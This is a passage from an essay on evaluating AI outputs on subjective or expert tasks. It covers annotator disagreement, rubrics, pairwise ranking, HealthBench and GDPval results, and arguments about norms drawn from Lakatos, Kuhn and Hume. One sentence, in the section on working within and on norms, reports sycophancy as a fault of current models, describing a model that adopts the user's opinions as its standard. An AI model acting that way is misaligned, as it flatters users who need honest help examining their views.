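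The Learning with Disagreements competitions test such methods on shared data. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. The two tasks were to predict each item's soft label and to predict what each annotator had said. The organisers dropped cross-entropy, which they said had counterintuitive properties. For unordered labels they used Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the probabilities. For ratings on a scale they used Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far apart the ratings are, so if everyone rates a reply 1 out of 6 for sarcasm, a model that predicts 2 does better than one that predicts 6.

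The table shows the best score on each dataset and, in brackets, the score for always giving the most frequent answer. Lower scores are better. Only scores in the same cell are comparable, because the units differ.

| What annotators judged | Number of annotators | Soft-label distance | Error on individual labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, from 1 to 6 | 872 | 0.746 (1.170) | 0.156 (0.239) |
| Irony, yes or no | 506 | 0.422 (0.518) | 0.289 (0.316) |
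| Paraphrase, from −5 to 5 | 4 | 0.983 (3.231) | 0.080 (0.362) |
| Inference, three labels | 4 | 0.233 (0.595) | 0.124 (0.345) |

The best systems did very well on the last two datasets, where the same four people had labeled nearly everything. These systems could also use the annotators' written explanations, so the gains may not all come from learning how each annotator labels. Predicting what a particular person will find ironic from a few examples is apparently still very hard. On the irony dataset, with 506 annotators and nine languages, the best system got about 29% of individual labels wrong, compared with about 32% for always giving the most frequent answer.

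The overall winner was Sorensen and Choi's *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), which put as many of an annotator's earlier labels into the prompt as would fit. Those examples produced large gains, while adding the annotator's demographic details made almost no difference. The runner-up, which Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, also relied on annotators' earlier labels. The top three systems all predicted individual labels and then combined them into soft labels.

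This is a better result for individual modelling than one team got in the previous edition. In *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* (2023), a model of individual annotators failed to beat a simple baseline on the competition's measures. The team still defended the model because it preserved minority views, and blamed its poor scores on measures that captured only the overall level of disagreement. The organisers of that edition wrote in *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) that the right form of evaluation needed more thought. Leonardelli and colleagues wrote much the same two years later, after several new measures had been introduced. They also point out that every annotator in the test data had appeared in the training data, so the results do not show whether these systems can predict the views of someone new.

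### One standard or many beliefs

Some users need a dataset whose labels follow one standard instead of recording every opinion. A social media company with a hate speech policy, for example, wants a model that applies the policy consistently, whether or not the annotators agree with it. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Paul Röttger and colleagues argue that dataset designers should choose between two paradigms before they collect any labels. Designers following the descriptive paradigm ask annotators for their own beliefs, as in a survey, while those following the prescriptive paradigm write down one belief and ask annotators to apply it.

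In prescriptive work, disagreement means that an annotator has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap, while in descriptive work it may itself be the finding. Röttger and colleagues complain that most dataset designers don't choose between the two aims, and end up with labels that are neither a usable survey of opinion nor a consistent application of one standard.

To show how much the choice matters, the team randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and all three labeled the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition.

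| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The kappa here is Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two raters. The short definition did not reduce disagreement, and the annotators who received it seem to have relied on their own views. Detailed guidelines nearly eliminated the disagreement. The place of hate speech detection on the intersubjectivity spectrum therefore depends on what the annotators have to do.

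Aroyo and Welty would presumably say that the guidelines had artificially raised the agreement scores. They would be right if the goal were to learn what people find hateful, since the second group's labels reflect the guidelines more than the annotators' own views. But a moderator who removes a post should be able to cite a rule rather than a majority vote among strangers. Röttger and colleagues note that people can read and challenge a written standard.

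Neither paradigm is easy to carry out. Prescriptive guidelines never cover every case, so annotators always have to use some personal judgement, and whoever writes the guidelines may ignore minority views. The quality of a descriptive dataset depends on how representative its annotators are, and Röttger and colleagues think a representative sample takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item.

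### Ambiguous and polyphonic inputs

Even in a descriptive dataset, annotators can disagree for more than one reason, and a model should respond to each differently. Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* An input is ambiguous when information is missing and people fill the gap differently. For example, "I will take this b\*tch out" could refer to a person or a dog. An input is polyphonic when its meaning is clear but people still have different valid views of it. Their example is "I hate boomers", which everyone understands, though people disagree about whether boomers count as a target of hate speech.

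An input can also be both. "Wow, they are such a great community" may be sarcastic, and if it is, people can disagree about how bad that is. Similarly, the model can ask the patient how long the symptoms have lasted, but no extra fact about them will settle how much discomfort a person should put up with.

The distinction is useful, but supplying the missing information won't necessarily make people agree. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's raters disagreed more when they had more context, perhaps because they had relied on shared default readings without it, and the added context gave them more to interpret.

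Khurana and colleagues turn the distinction into seven requirements for models that deal with subjective inputs. A model should:

1. recognise when an input calls for more than one view;
2. recognise whether the input is ambiguous, polyphonic or both;
3. recognise why;
4. predict people's judgements accurately;
5. match how common each opinion is;
6. represent all relevant perspectives, including those of minorities;
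7. express them without making the answer worse to use.

They then checked which requirements 64 papers had evaluated. Most concentrated on the fourth. Only one explicitly tested whether a model could identify why an input was subjective, none explicitly tested whether it could identify the type of subjectivity, and none studied the seventh requirement. These counts are a rough guide, since a single author classified each paper and the search was not exhaustive. Still, a model could do well on nearly all of these tests by predicting how people's answers would split, such as 6 to 4, without identifying what they disagreed about.

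The sixth and seventh requirements can also conflict, because a reply that lists every perspective may overwhelm the person who asked. Researchers in pluralistic alignment study how a model should present several views. Measuring the result is harder still, because distances between soft labels can only be computed over a fixed set of answers. They work for labeling the sentence "I hate boomers" but not for an essay on whether we should fear death. For free text, researchers mostly use other language models to check whether a reply covers the necessary perspectives, but Khurana and colleagues warn that these judges have their own biases.

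### Criticisms and replies

Some of the most useful criticism of perspectivism comes from researchers who share its aims. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) accept that disagreement carries information but question how people use it.

They object, for example, to explaining disagreement mainly by demographic group. In one study they cite, age, gender, education and sexual orientation, each taken alone, did not effectively predict disagreement about hate speech. In another, race mattered but gender and education did not, while people's social media use and opinions about toxic content online helped greatly. Xu and Jurgens add that demographic details often explain little on less socially charged tasks such as inference. They warn against assuming that each member of a group holds the group's average view. A model built on this assumption can attribute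 stereotypes to the minorities it is supposed to represent.

Perspectivists can answer that they do not need demographics to predict individuals. Sorensen and Choi's system did better with a person's past labels. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) groups annotators by how often they agree with each other, and identifies them only by anonymous ID numbers. Demographic data is still useful for recruiting annotators. Fleisig and colleagues think it is important to hear from people of different backgrounds even if they turn out to agree.

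Keeping every label also means keeping the careless ones. If three of ten annotators miscount the divisors of 196, a model scored against the soft label does best by giving a 30% probability to wrong answers. Filtering by agreement would remove sincere dissenters along with the spammers. Fleisig and colleagues instead suggest adding items with obvious answers, as Nie and colleagues did, or asking people the same question twice. But repeating questions may also flag people who aren't spammers. According to Xu and Jurgens, one study of four language tasks found that annotators gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time. Some of the four people who thought "I hate boomers" was harmless might answer differently if asked again a week later.

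Another complaint is that perspectivists often still evaluate their models against majority labels. Belay and colleagues did this two years after Fleisig and colleagues criticised the practice. They tested their method on 40 datasets in 18 languages and report that it beats both majority voting and modelling each annotator separately, but they scored it against the majority label. A model would get no credit on that test for perfectly predicting what the minority thinks. The practice is understandable, since most deployed systems have to produce one output. A moderator, for example, must either remove a post or leave it up.

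The hardest criticism to answer is that perspectivists often do not specify which disagreements are acceptable. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of a painting of a bird, which an annotator could reasonably label "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". Somebody has to decide which labels are reasonable, and that is much harder for hate speech. Using a soft label still means deciding whose opinion counts, because giving everyone's opinion equal weight is one such decision.

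Fleisig and colleagues want designers to make that choice openly, somewhere between a "democratic" extreme, where everyone affected has a say, and an "expert-driven" one. They consider it unreasonable to use annotators without medical training for work that requires medical knowledge, and they also count lived experience as a form of expertise. In Aroyo and Welty's study, medical experts were slightly less accurate than ordinary annotators (0.79 against 0.81), but that task depended on literal reading. The experts scored lower partly because they marked relations that they knew to be true but that the sentence did not express.

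## The case for measuring expert judgement

Advising a patient takes medical knowledge, unlike Aroyo and Welty's reading task, so a third camp would have doctors assess the reply even though no answer key exists. This camp thinks people evaluating AI can work the way essay examiners do. Two history essays can reach opposite conclusions and both deserve high marks, so examiners agree on criteria, practise on sample essays and check each other's marks. Unlike perspectivists, members of this camp usually want a single score, and they see disagreement between trained examiners mainly as a limit on its precision.

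### Reliability and validity

Scores are reliable if another rater, or the same rater a month later, would give nearly the same scores. They are valid if they measure what they are meant to measure. A teacher who marks essays by counting words gives perfectly reliable scores, but they measure only length.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recount how researchers at UCLA sorted television programmes by how violent they were and concentrated on getting their raters to agree. The raters did agree, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the action crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept.

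Ratings can also be valid on average without being very reliable. If ten good teachers mark an essay, their marks might range from 55 to 75. The average could be a fair measure of the essay, while any one teacher's mark could be well off. If *r* is the correlation between two raters' marks and their errors are independent, the reliability of an average over *k* raters is

rₖ = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

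With *r* = 0.4, averaging four raters gives a reliability of 1.6 / 2.2, or about 0.73. But averaging doesn't remove errors that the raters share. If all four score long essays too highly because they like length, the average scores for those essays will also be too high.

Validity is a problem for checkable tasks too. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the thing it is meant to measure. One of their examples is GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that researchers use to measure reasoning. Its answers are easy to check, but a model also needs reading comprehension and arithmetic to find them, so a low score could reflect weakness in any of the three skills.

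Of the benchmarks, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, and 13.0% used human ratings. Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Bean and colleagues recommend first defining the quality being measured, then testing its components separately and studying models' errors. For subjective ratings, they want evaluators to report how much raters vary, not just a single number. Their review also relied on expert judgement. A second reviewer independently assessed 46 of the papers, and the average chance-corrected agreement was 0.52.

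### Scoring with a rubric

Evaluators took rubrics from education. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish three levels of detail. A holistic rubric produces one overall judgement, an analytic rubric scores several qualities separately, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no criteria. With weights added, an atomic rubric works like this:

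1. Experts write criteria for a particular prompt.
2. They give each criterion a number of points, with negative points for harmful content.
3. A person or an LLM judge decides which criteria the answer meets.
4. The evaluator adds up the points for those criteria and divides by the highest possible total.

Suppose the patient's symptoms could be an emergency, and doctors write this rubric:

| Criterion | Points |
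|---|---|
| Urges the patient to get urgent care | +10 |
| Asks how long the symptoms have lasted | +5 |
| Recommends a dose that nothing in the conversation supports | −8 |

A reply that advises urgent care but also recommends an unsupported dose gets 10 − 8 = 2 points out of a possible 15, or about 13%.

The rubric allows replies to vary widely. One reply could be three blunt sentences, and another could reassure the patient and explain what the doctors will look for. If both tell the patient to seek urgent care, ask about duration and recommend no dose, both get 15. Replies can also get the same score by meeting different criteria. Suppose the doctors add 5 points for naming signs that mean the patient should call an ambulance, which raises the maximum to 20. A reply that recommends urgent care and asks about duration would get 15, and so would one that recommends urgent care and names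 the signs instead.

Those two replies are equally good only if the weights are right. The original rubric gives 2 points to the reply with the unsupported dose and 0 to a useless but harmless reply. If the dose could kill the patient, the harmless reply should score higher.

### Comparing answers in pairs

A rater may find it hard to say whether a poem about time deserves 6 or 7 out of 10, but easy to say which of two poems is better. In a blind pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt without knowing who wrote them, and picks one or declares a tie. Evaluators often turn many such choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each competitor *i* a positive strength *s*, and the probability that *i* beats *j* is

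P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

The evaluator looks for the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. If readers prefer poem A to poem B in 20 of 30 comparisons, and B to C in 20 of 30, then A is twice as strong as B and B is twice as strong as C, so the strengths can be 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has compared A with C, but the model predicts that A would win 4 / (4 + 1) = 80% of the time.

That prediction assumes that a single scale can describe how good the poems are. But readers might prefer C to A in 20 of 30 comparisons, perhaps because A has the best images, B the best rhythm and C the best ending. The preferences would then form a circle, and the best-fitting model would give all three poems the same strength, even though readers had a clear preference in every pair.

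Strengths are also only relative, so a model can rank first without writing a good poem unless the comparisons include good human work.

### Rating the whole answer

In holistic rating, an expert reads an answer and gives it one grade. Examiners usually start by practising on sample answers with agreed grades. They discuss the cases where they differ, then grade new answers independently. If two grades are far apart, a third examiner can decide.

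Kraus and Kroll recommend much the same for AI evaluation, including practice rounds and short sessions that don't tire the raters. They also warn against defining vague concepts exhaustively, because rigid rules stop raters from using what they know. An expert can mark down a reply to the patient for being cold even if nobody thought to write a criterion about warmth. But you can't tell from a grade of 3 out of 5 whether the reply was cold or medically wrong.

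### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies weighted rubrics to 5,000 conversations about health between a model and a patient or clinician. Language models generated most of the conversations, and people trying to make models fail produced others. OpenAI built the benchmark with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, as Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation, with weights from −10 to +10. The model being tested writes the next reply, and GPT-4.1 decides which criteria it meets. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible, as in the example above, according to *TheraAgent* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a system for planning treatments.

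In 2025, OpenAI reported HealthBench scores of 32.0% for GPT-4o, 41.8% for o1 and 59.8% for o3. LLMReference's results page, *HealthBench*, lists a preview of GPT-5.6 at 55.6% in June 2026, or 57.0% after an adjustment for length. The preview's unadjusted score is lower than o3's, but this may reflect the length of its replies rather than weaker medical knowledge. They averaged 1,764 characters, and a short reply has less room to meet ten criteria.

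A newer version, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases in which a clinician consults the model. *InclusionMed* (2026), which includes it in a larger set of medical tests, notes that its standard score is adjusted for length. OpenAI also had physicians with matching specialties answer every case, with unlimited time and web access. According to the benchmark's abstract, which Wizwand reproduces, GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored higher than the physicians. As of September 2026, Vellum listed scores of 63.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 60.9% for Claude Fable 5, 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 56.6% for Claude Fable 5.1.

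A model can beat physicians on rubrics that physicians wrote. Someone writing a rubric has time to list everything a good reply might include, while a doctor answering a colleague may leave out what both already know, so the models' higher scores may reflect better advice, more complete advice or both. Neither version of HealthBench measures whether patients who follow the advice get better, so the benchmark's validity depends on the physicians' opinion of what good advice contains.

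### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used blind pairwise comparison to test models from OpenAI and other companies on professional work. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. One task is to make a one-page plan of a touring band's stage, showing every microphone and monitor. A typical task would take an expert about seven hours. The experts who wrote the tasks averaged 14 years' experience, and OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants.

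For a subset of 220 tasks, experts in the relevant occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. Each model did each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of nine comparisons per task for each model. The blinding was imperfect because Grok's work sometimes identified it by name.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in these first results, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. GPT-5's win rate was 39.0% and GPT-4o's was 12.5%. Claude was especially good at layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. A client who cares only about the calculations might therefore prefer GPT-5, despite its lower win rate. Telling GPT-5 to check its formatting and avoid wordiness raised its win rate by five percentage points.

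Win rates also don't show how badly a model loses, because a pairwise comparison counts a catastrophic error and an ugly slide as the same loss. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, their most common verdict was that the model's work was acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29% of the losses as bad or catastrophic. About 3% of all the losses they reviewed were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis. They also thought the model's work was better than the human's in 23% of the losses, so the result can depend heavily on who grades it.

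The latest large comparison is Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which gives models web access and ranks them by Elo rating. Elo ratings, which are best known from chess, use the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rating, 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The scale is fixed so that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has a rating of 1600. The formula predicts that Claude Opus 5.5 would beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash about 82% of the time but would beat Muse Wonder Full only 51% of the time. The margin of error is about 26 points either way, so the top three are effectively tied. These ratings compare models only with each other, so they can't be compared with the 47.6% from 2025 or used to tell how often the leading models now beat human experts.

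### How closely experts and graders agree

HealthBench and GDPval tested how well experts agree with each other and whether an automated grader agrees with them. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) gives similar figures for MedHELM, a set of 121 kinds of medical task graded by a panel of LLMs. The rows use different measures, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

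| Evaluation | Measure | Between experts | Grader and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Macro F1 | 0.57 to 0.73, depending on theme | 0.709 |
| MedHELM | Intraclass correlation | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| GDPval | Pairwise agreement | 70.8% | 65.7% |

Macro F1 scores how well one rater's labels match another's, separately for "met" and "not met", and averages the two scores, so a grader cannot do well by always saying "met". Intraclass correlation is 1 when raters give identical ratings and about 0 when their ratings of the same answer are no more alike than their ratings of different answers. The GDPval measure gives full credit when two graders reach the same verdict and half credit when one declares a tie and the other doesn't. Graders who tossed coins and never declared ties would get 50%, so 70.8% is only about 21 points better than chance.

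Automated graders do about as well as a second expert on the medical sets and slightly worse on GDPval. LLM judges can have several biases. For example, OpenAI's GDPval grader matched the experts less well when it graded OpenAI's own stronger models. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, tested newer judges on GDPval tasks. Three judges agreed with each other on 72% to 77% of comparisons, and the judge the paper used agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons.

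A grader that matches physicians as well as they match each other may still repeat their mistakes, so it helps to know why physicians disagree. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements in which 186 physicians assessed whether a reply met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked 77% of criteria as met, so they would often have agreed by chance. A rough correction for this gives a kappa a little under 0.4.

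Few of these disagreements came from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. Replacing the strictest physicians would do little to reduce disagreement. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was badly phrased, compared with 13.4% where only the medicine was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. This is encouraging because designers can add missing context but can't remove medical uncertainty. However, these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

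Some of the remaining disagreement may come from individual physicians being inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas could not test this, because no physician judged the same case twice, but they cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If HealthBench's physicians are similar, many of their disagreements do not reflect settled differences of opinion, and averaging judgements from more physicians would help.

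### Expert readers and lay readers

Doctors are an obvious choice to judge medical advice, but it's less clear who should judge a poem. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, studied this question using short pieces of prose. Writers with graduate training and three leading AI models imitated the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Expert and lay readers then compared the results in blind pairs.

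When the models worked from prompts alone, experts strongly preferred the human writers for both quality and faithfulness to the style. Lay readers had no consistent preference. The two groups seem to have differed partly because clichés and other habits in the models' prose bothered experts more. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the experts came to prefer the AI's versions, so they were evidently not just loyal to human writing.

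An evaluator therefore has to decide whose enjoyment or approval the score should represent. If the poem is for a birthday card, a lay panel may be more valid, even if poets would agree with each other more. A literary magazine that wants to know whether a model can write something it would publish needs its own editors to judge the work.

### What criteria leave out

Critics of rubrics object that experts choose criteria that are easy to write down. A rubric for "Should we fear death?" could give points for distinguishing the fear of dying from the fear of being dead, and for considering the argument that nothing can harm the dead. A reply could earn those points while reasoning badly about both. Likewise, a reply to the patient could put the advice to get urgent care in its last line, after five paragraphs about herbal tea, and still get all 10 points.

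One option is to write criteria that ask for more judgement, such as "reasons carefully about the objection". Borgohain and Mariathas found that raters disagreed more on criteria with evaluative language, but the wording of the criterion, its length and the length of the reply together explained only about 1% of the disagreement. They had just 34 criteria, so the result is tentative, but it suggests that designers can include harder-to-define qualities without making ratings much less reliable.

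Designers can also stop a model from making up for a serious fault with points earned elsewhere. In the version of Harvey's legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs, even work that passes every criterion gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination (a significant invented claim). In GDP.pdf, a test of reading professional documents, an answer must meet every criterion to pass a task. The best model in September, GPT-6 Astra, passed 33.2% of the tasks (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Such rules would deal with the dangerous dose, but not with a quality that no criterion covers.

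Evaluators can combine rubrics with pairwise comparisons. Artificial Analysis' AA-Briefcase, which tests models on long office projects, uses rubrics to check whether the work is correct and comparisons to judge its analysis and presentation. Evaluators could also look for cases in which experts prefer the answer with the lower rubric score. If the experts can explain why, their reason can become a new criterion. This is slow, since GDPval's experts took over an hour per comparison, but it only has to be done on a sample.

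Experts sometimes can't explain their preference, which makes it hard to know whether to trust it. They may have noticed a real difference that nobody has put into words, or they may just prefer the better-looking slides. With a written criterion, critics can at least see the reason for a judgement and dispute it.

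## The case for looking at the norms behind good answers

When people dispute a criterion, they have to argue about what makes an answer good. A fourth camp thinks evaluators should pay much more attention to those arguments. It starts from the norms, or shared standards, of the people who do a task, such as doctors' norms for giving advice or philosophers' norms for arguing. The expert-judgement camp mostly uses such norms to produce a score. The fourth camp also asks where the norms come from, whether they are any good and how a model could help people improve them.

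Andre Ye's 2026 essay on working within and on norms gives the fullest version of the idea for AI. Ye accepts that dividing tasks into objective and subjective is useful, but argues that both kinds of task have standards, and that people keep revising those standards by giving reasons.

### Two arguments for free will

People disagree about whether we have free will. An evaluator could record how opinion splits, as perspectivists do with hate speech, but Ye thinks this measures the wrong thing, because views about free will, unlike favourite ice cream flavours, should rest on reasons, and some reasons are better than others.

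Ye compares two arguments that we have free will. In the first, a person says that when they decide to raise their hand, they directly experience themselves as the author of the act. They conclude that free will exists because this experience is undeniable. In the second, a person grants that earlier events may cause everything we do, but says that what we care about is acting on our own reasons and values without anyone forcing us, which we can do even if our neurons follow physical laws.

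Ye expects most people to find the second argument better, and they should. The first jumps from a feeling of authorship to the existence of free will, though somebody could have that feeling and be wrong about what moved their hand. The second identifies a particular threat to free will and explains why it doesn't undermine the important kind of freedom. People who think that freedom requires being able to have done otherwise will object that this argument is about a different kind of freedom. But they can recognise it as the stronger argument while rejecting the conclusion that both share.

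Literature is a harder case, since readers rarely argue their way to liking a poem. Ye looks at canons, the works that people regard as essential to a literary tradition and that critics use as a standard for judging new work. For example, the canon of nineteenth-century American literature includes Melville, Hawthorne, Whitman and Twain, and embodies certain values about individualism and nature. Feminist critics showed how canons had excluded women, and postcolonial critics showed how Western canons had helped to justify colonial power. Universities then changed what they taught. Ye counts this as progress, though not towards a fixed truth.

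Ye gives no evidence of how much of the change the arguments caused. Universities were also admitting and hiring different people, who might have taught different books anyway. But an evaluator needs only the weaker claim that people can assess reasons for a standard without sharing the critic's taste. For example, anyone can check whether a syllabus leaves out women who wrote at the same time as Melville, whatever they think of *Moby-Dick*.

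### Choices behind right answers

Tasks called objective also depend on choices, though people may have made those choices so long ago that nobody notices them. For example, 196 has nine divisors because school mathematics counts only positive ones, and it would have eighteen if negative ones counted too.

Researchers always have to make other choices. There are infinitely many true statements like 1 + 2 = 3, so mathematicians have to decide which truths are worth proving. Historians can use documents to establish when a factory opened, but they still have to choose whether a history of the Industrial Revolution should centre on inventors, factory workers or the colonies that supplied raw materials. Ye does not conclude that history is just storytelling, because some accounts have better evidence than others.

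Mathematicians have also disagreed about what a proof is for. Henri Poincaré denied that checking every step of a proof amounts to understanding it. David Hilbert argued for a more formal approach, which won and now underlies systems like Lean. The mathematicians who find OpenAI's certified proofs opaque make much the same complaint as Poincaré.

Ye draws on Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* to discuss science. Kuhn uses "paradigm" to mean a shared framework of vocabulary, methods and standards that determines what counts as a meaningful question or an error. Progress is easy to measure while scientists share a paradigm. When physicists moved from Newton's theory to general relativity, they also changed their minds about which questions were worth asking.

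Kuhn thought that scientists have objective grounds for choosing between theories. Philosopher Helen Longino's *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996) lists five values that he regarded as such grounds: accuracy, consistency, simplicity, breadth of scope and fruitfulness (whether a theory leads to new findings). No theory can fully satisfy all five, and accuracy in particular tends to conflict with breadth. So two scientists who accept all five values can still prefer different theories, just as two doctors can agree on every criterion in a rubric but disagree about the weights.

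### How a picture frame changed a theorem

Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, first published in 1963–64, is Ye's main example of people revising norms in mathematics. It is a dialogue in which a teacher and pupils discuss Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. If V is the number of vertices (corners), E the number of edges and F the number of faces, then

V − E + F = 2

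A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Bağçe and Başkent (2009), in *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations*, go through the proof that the class discusses, which comes from the mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy:

1. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and made of rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. One face has gone, so V − E + F should now be 1.
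2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, which leaves the total unchanged.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time from the outside. Each removal takes away either one face and one edge, or one face, two edges and one vertex. The total is again unchanged.
4. The last triangle has 3 vertices, 3 edges and 1 face, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Putting back the missing face makes 2.

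A square picture frame with diagonal joints at the corners has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, so vertices minus edges plus faces equals 0. Cauchy's proof fails at the first step here because the frame is a ring, which can't be stretched flat after one face is removed. Cauchy had assumed, without saying so, that every polyhedron could be flattened this way.

The pupils could refuse to call the frame a polyhedron. They try this with several awkward solids, rewriting the definition each time, until they define a polyhedron as any system of polygons for which V − E + F = 2. The formula is then true by definition, but uninformative. A better repair puts the hidden assumption into the theorem: V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron that can be stretched flat once a face is removed. This excludes the frame for a reason, which leads to the more general result that each hole through a solid lowers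 the total by 2.

The useless definition breaks no rule of logic. Mathematicians reject it because, by their norms, a good theorem explains something and covers many cases. They also have to decide how far to question a proof before accepting it. Lakatos, quoted by Ye, says levels of rigour differ about "where criticism should stop and justification should start".

The example has limits. In dialogue reproduced in the forum thread *LAKATOS discussion*, the character Pi points out that the frame did not contradict the formula as people originally understood it. It became a counterexample only when they stretched the word "polyhedron" to cover it. So the class chose what to study, but that choice had no effect on the frame's total, which was 0. Lakatos also tidied up the history, as Bağçe and Başkent acknowledge, so the dialogue is a better guide to how such reasoning can go than to how it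 actually went. Real objects did play a part, however. Lakatos reports that crystals enclosing smaller crystals led the mathematician Hessel to another counterexample, a cube inside a cube.

### Working within norms and working on them

Ye calls what the class is doing intersubjective rationality. It is intersubjective because a community sustains the norms and no individual can set them alone, and rational because people can give reasons for and against them. Basile and colleagues' intersubjectivity spectrum instead measures how much people agree. A field could be highly rational in Ye's sense even if its members agreed on very little.

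People who work within norms take the standards as given and try to meet them, for example by proving a theorem in a formal system or writing in the style of a tradition. Working on norms means noticing which standards apply, comparing them with alternatives and changing them if there is good reason to. Euclid's parallel postulate says that through any point not on a line there is exactly one parallel to that line. For centuries mathematicians tried to derive it from his other axioms. In the nineteenth century János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky instead asked what geometry would be like if there were many parallels. The geometry they developed turned out to be consistent, and Einstein later used a more general one to describe spacetime.

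A model answering the patient works within norms when it tries to meet doctors' standards for safe advice. It works on norms when it helps the patient or the doctors consider whether those standards give enough weight to the cost of a visit. Ye thinks that many faults of current AI come from only working within norms. A sycophantic model, for instance, takes the user's opinions as the standard when the user needs help examining them. Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, similarly argues that AI systems should adapt to societies' changing norms, and that a fixed document cannot capture those norms.

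People can revise any norm and still have others to rely on, because they don't question them all at once. Ye draws here on the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who writes in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* that empirical knowledge is rational because it corrects itself and "can put any claim in jeopardy, though not all at once". A scientist who doubts a thermometer has to trust some other instrument to test it. Similarly, Lakatos's pupils question the first step of the proof while taking arithmetic for granted.

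But Sellars was writing about empirical knowledge, and Ye extends the remark to philosophy and literature. Observations can surprise scientists whatever they believe, but they surprise literary critics less often. Philosophers and critics have to rely mostly on arguments to correct their mistakes, and those arguments may not be strong enough.

### Hume's qualified judges

David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste*, wanted to know how some judgements of art could be better than others if beauty exists only in the mind. He thought it absurd to rank John Ogilby, a minor poet, with Milton, even if some readers preferred Ogilby. His standard was the joint verdict of good judges, who need five qualities:

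- strong sense;
- delicacy, the ability to notice small details;
- practice;
- experience of comparing many works;
- freedom from prejudice.

Hume illustrates delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel and call it good, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong, which shows that both men had noticed something real even though their reports differed.

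In Hume's story of the wine tasters, emptying the barrel settles the dispute, but critics usually have no such physical evidence. Hume suggests showing a bad critic a principle at work in examples he already admires, then showing that the same principle applies to the work in dispute. This is very close to what Ye describes, since the critic has to answer to a standard he has accepted.

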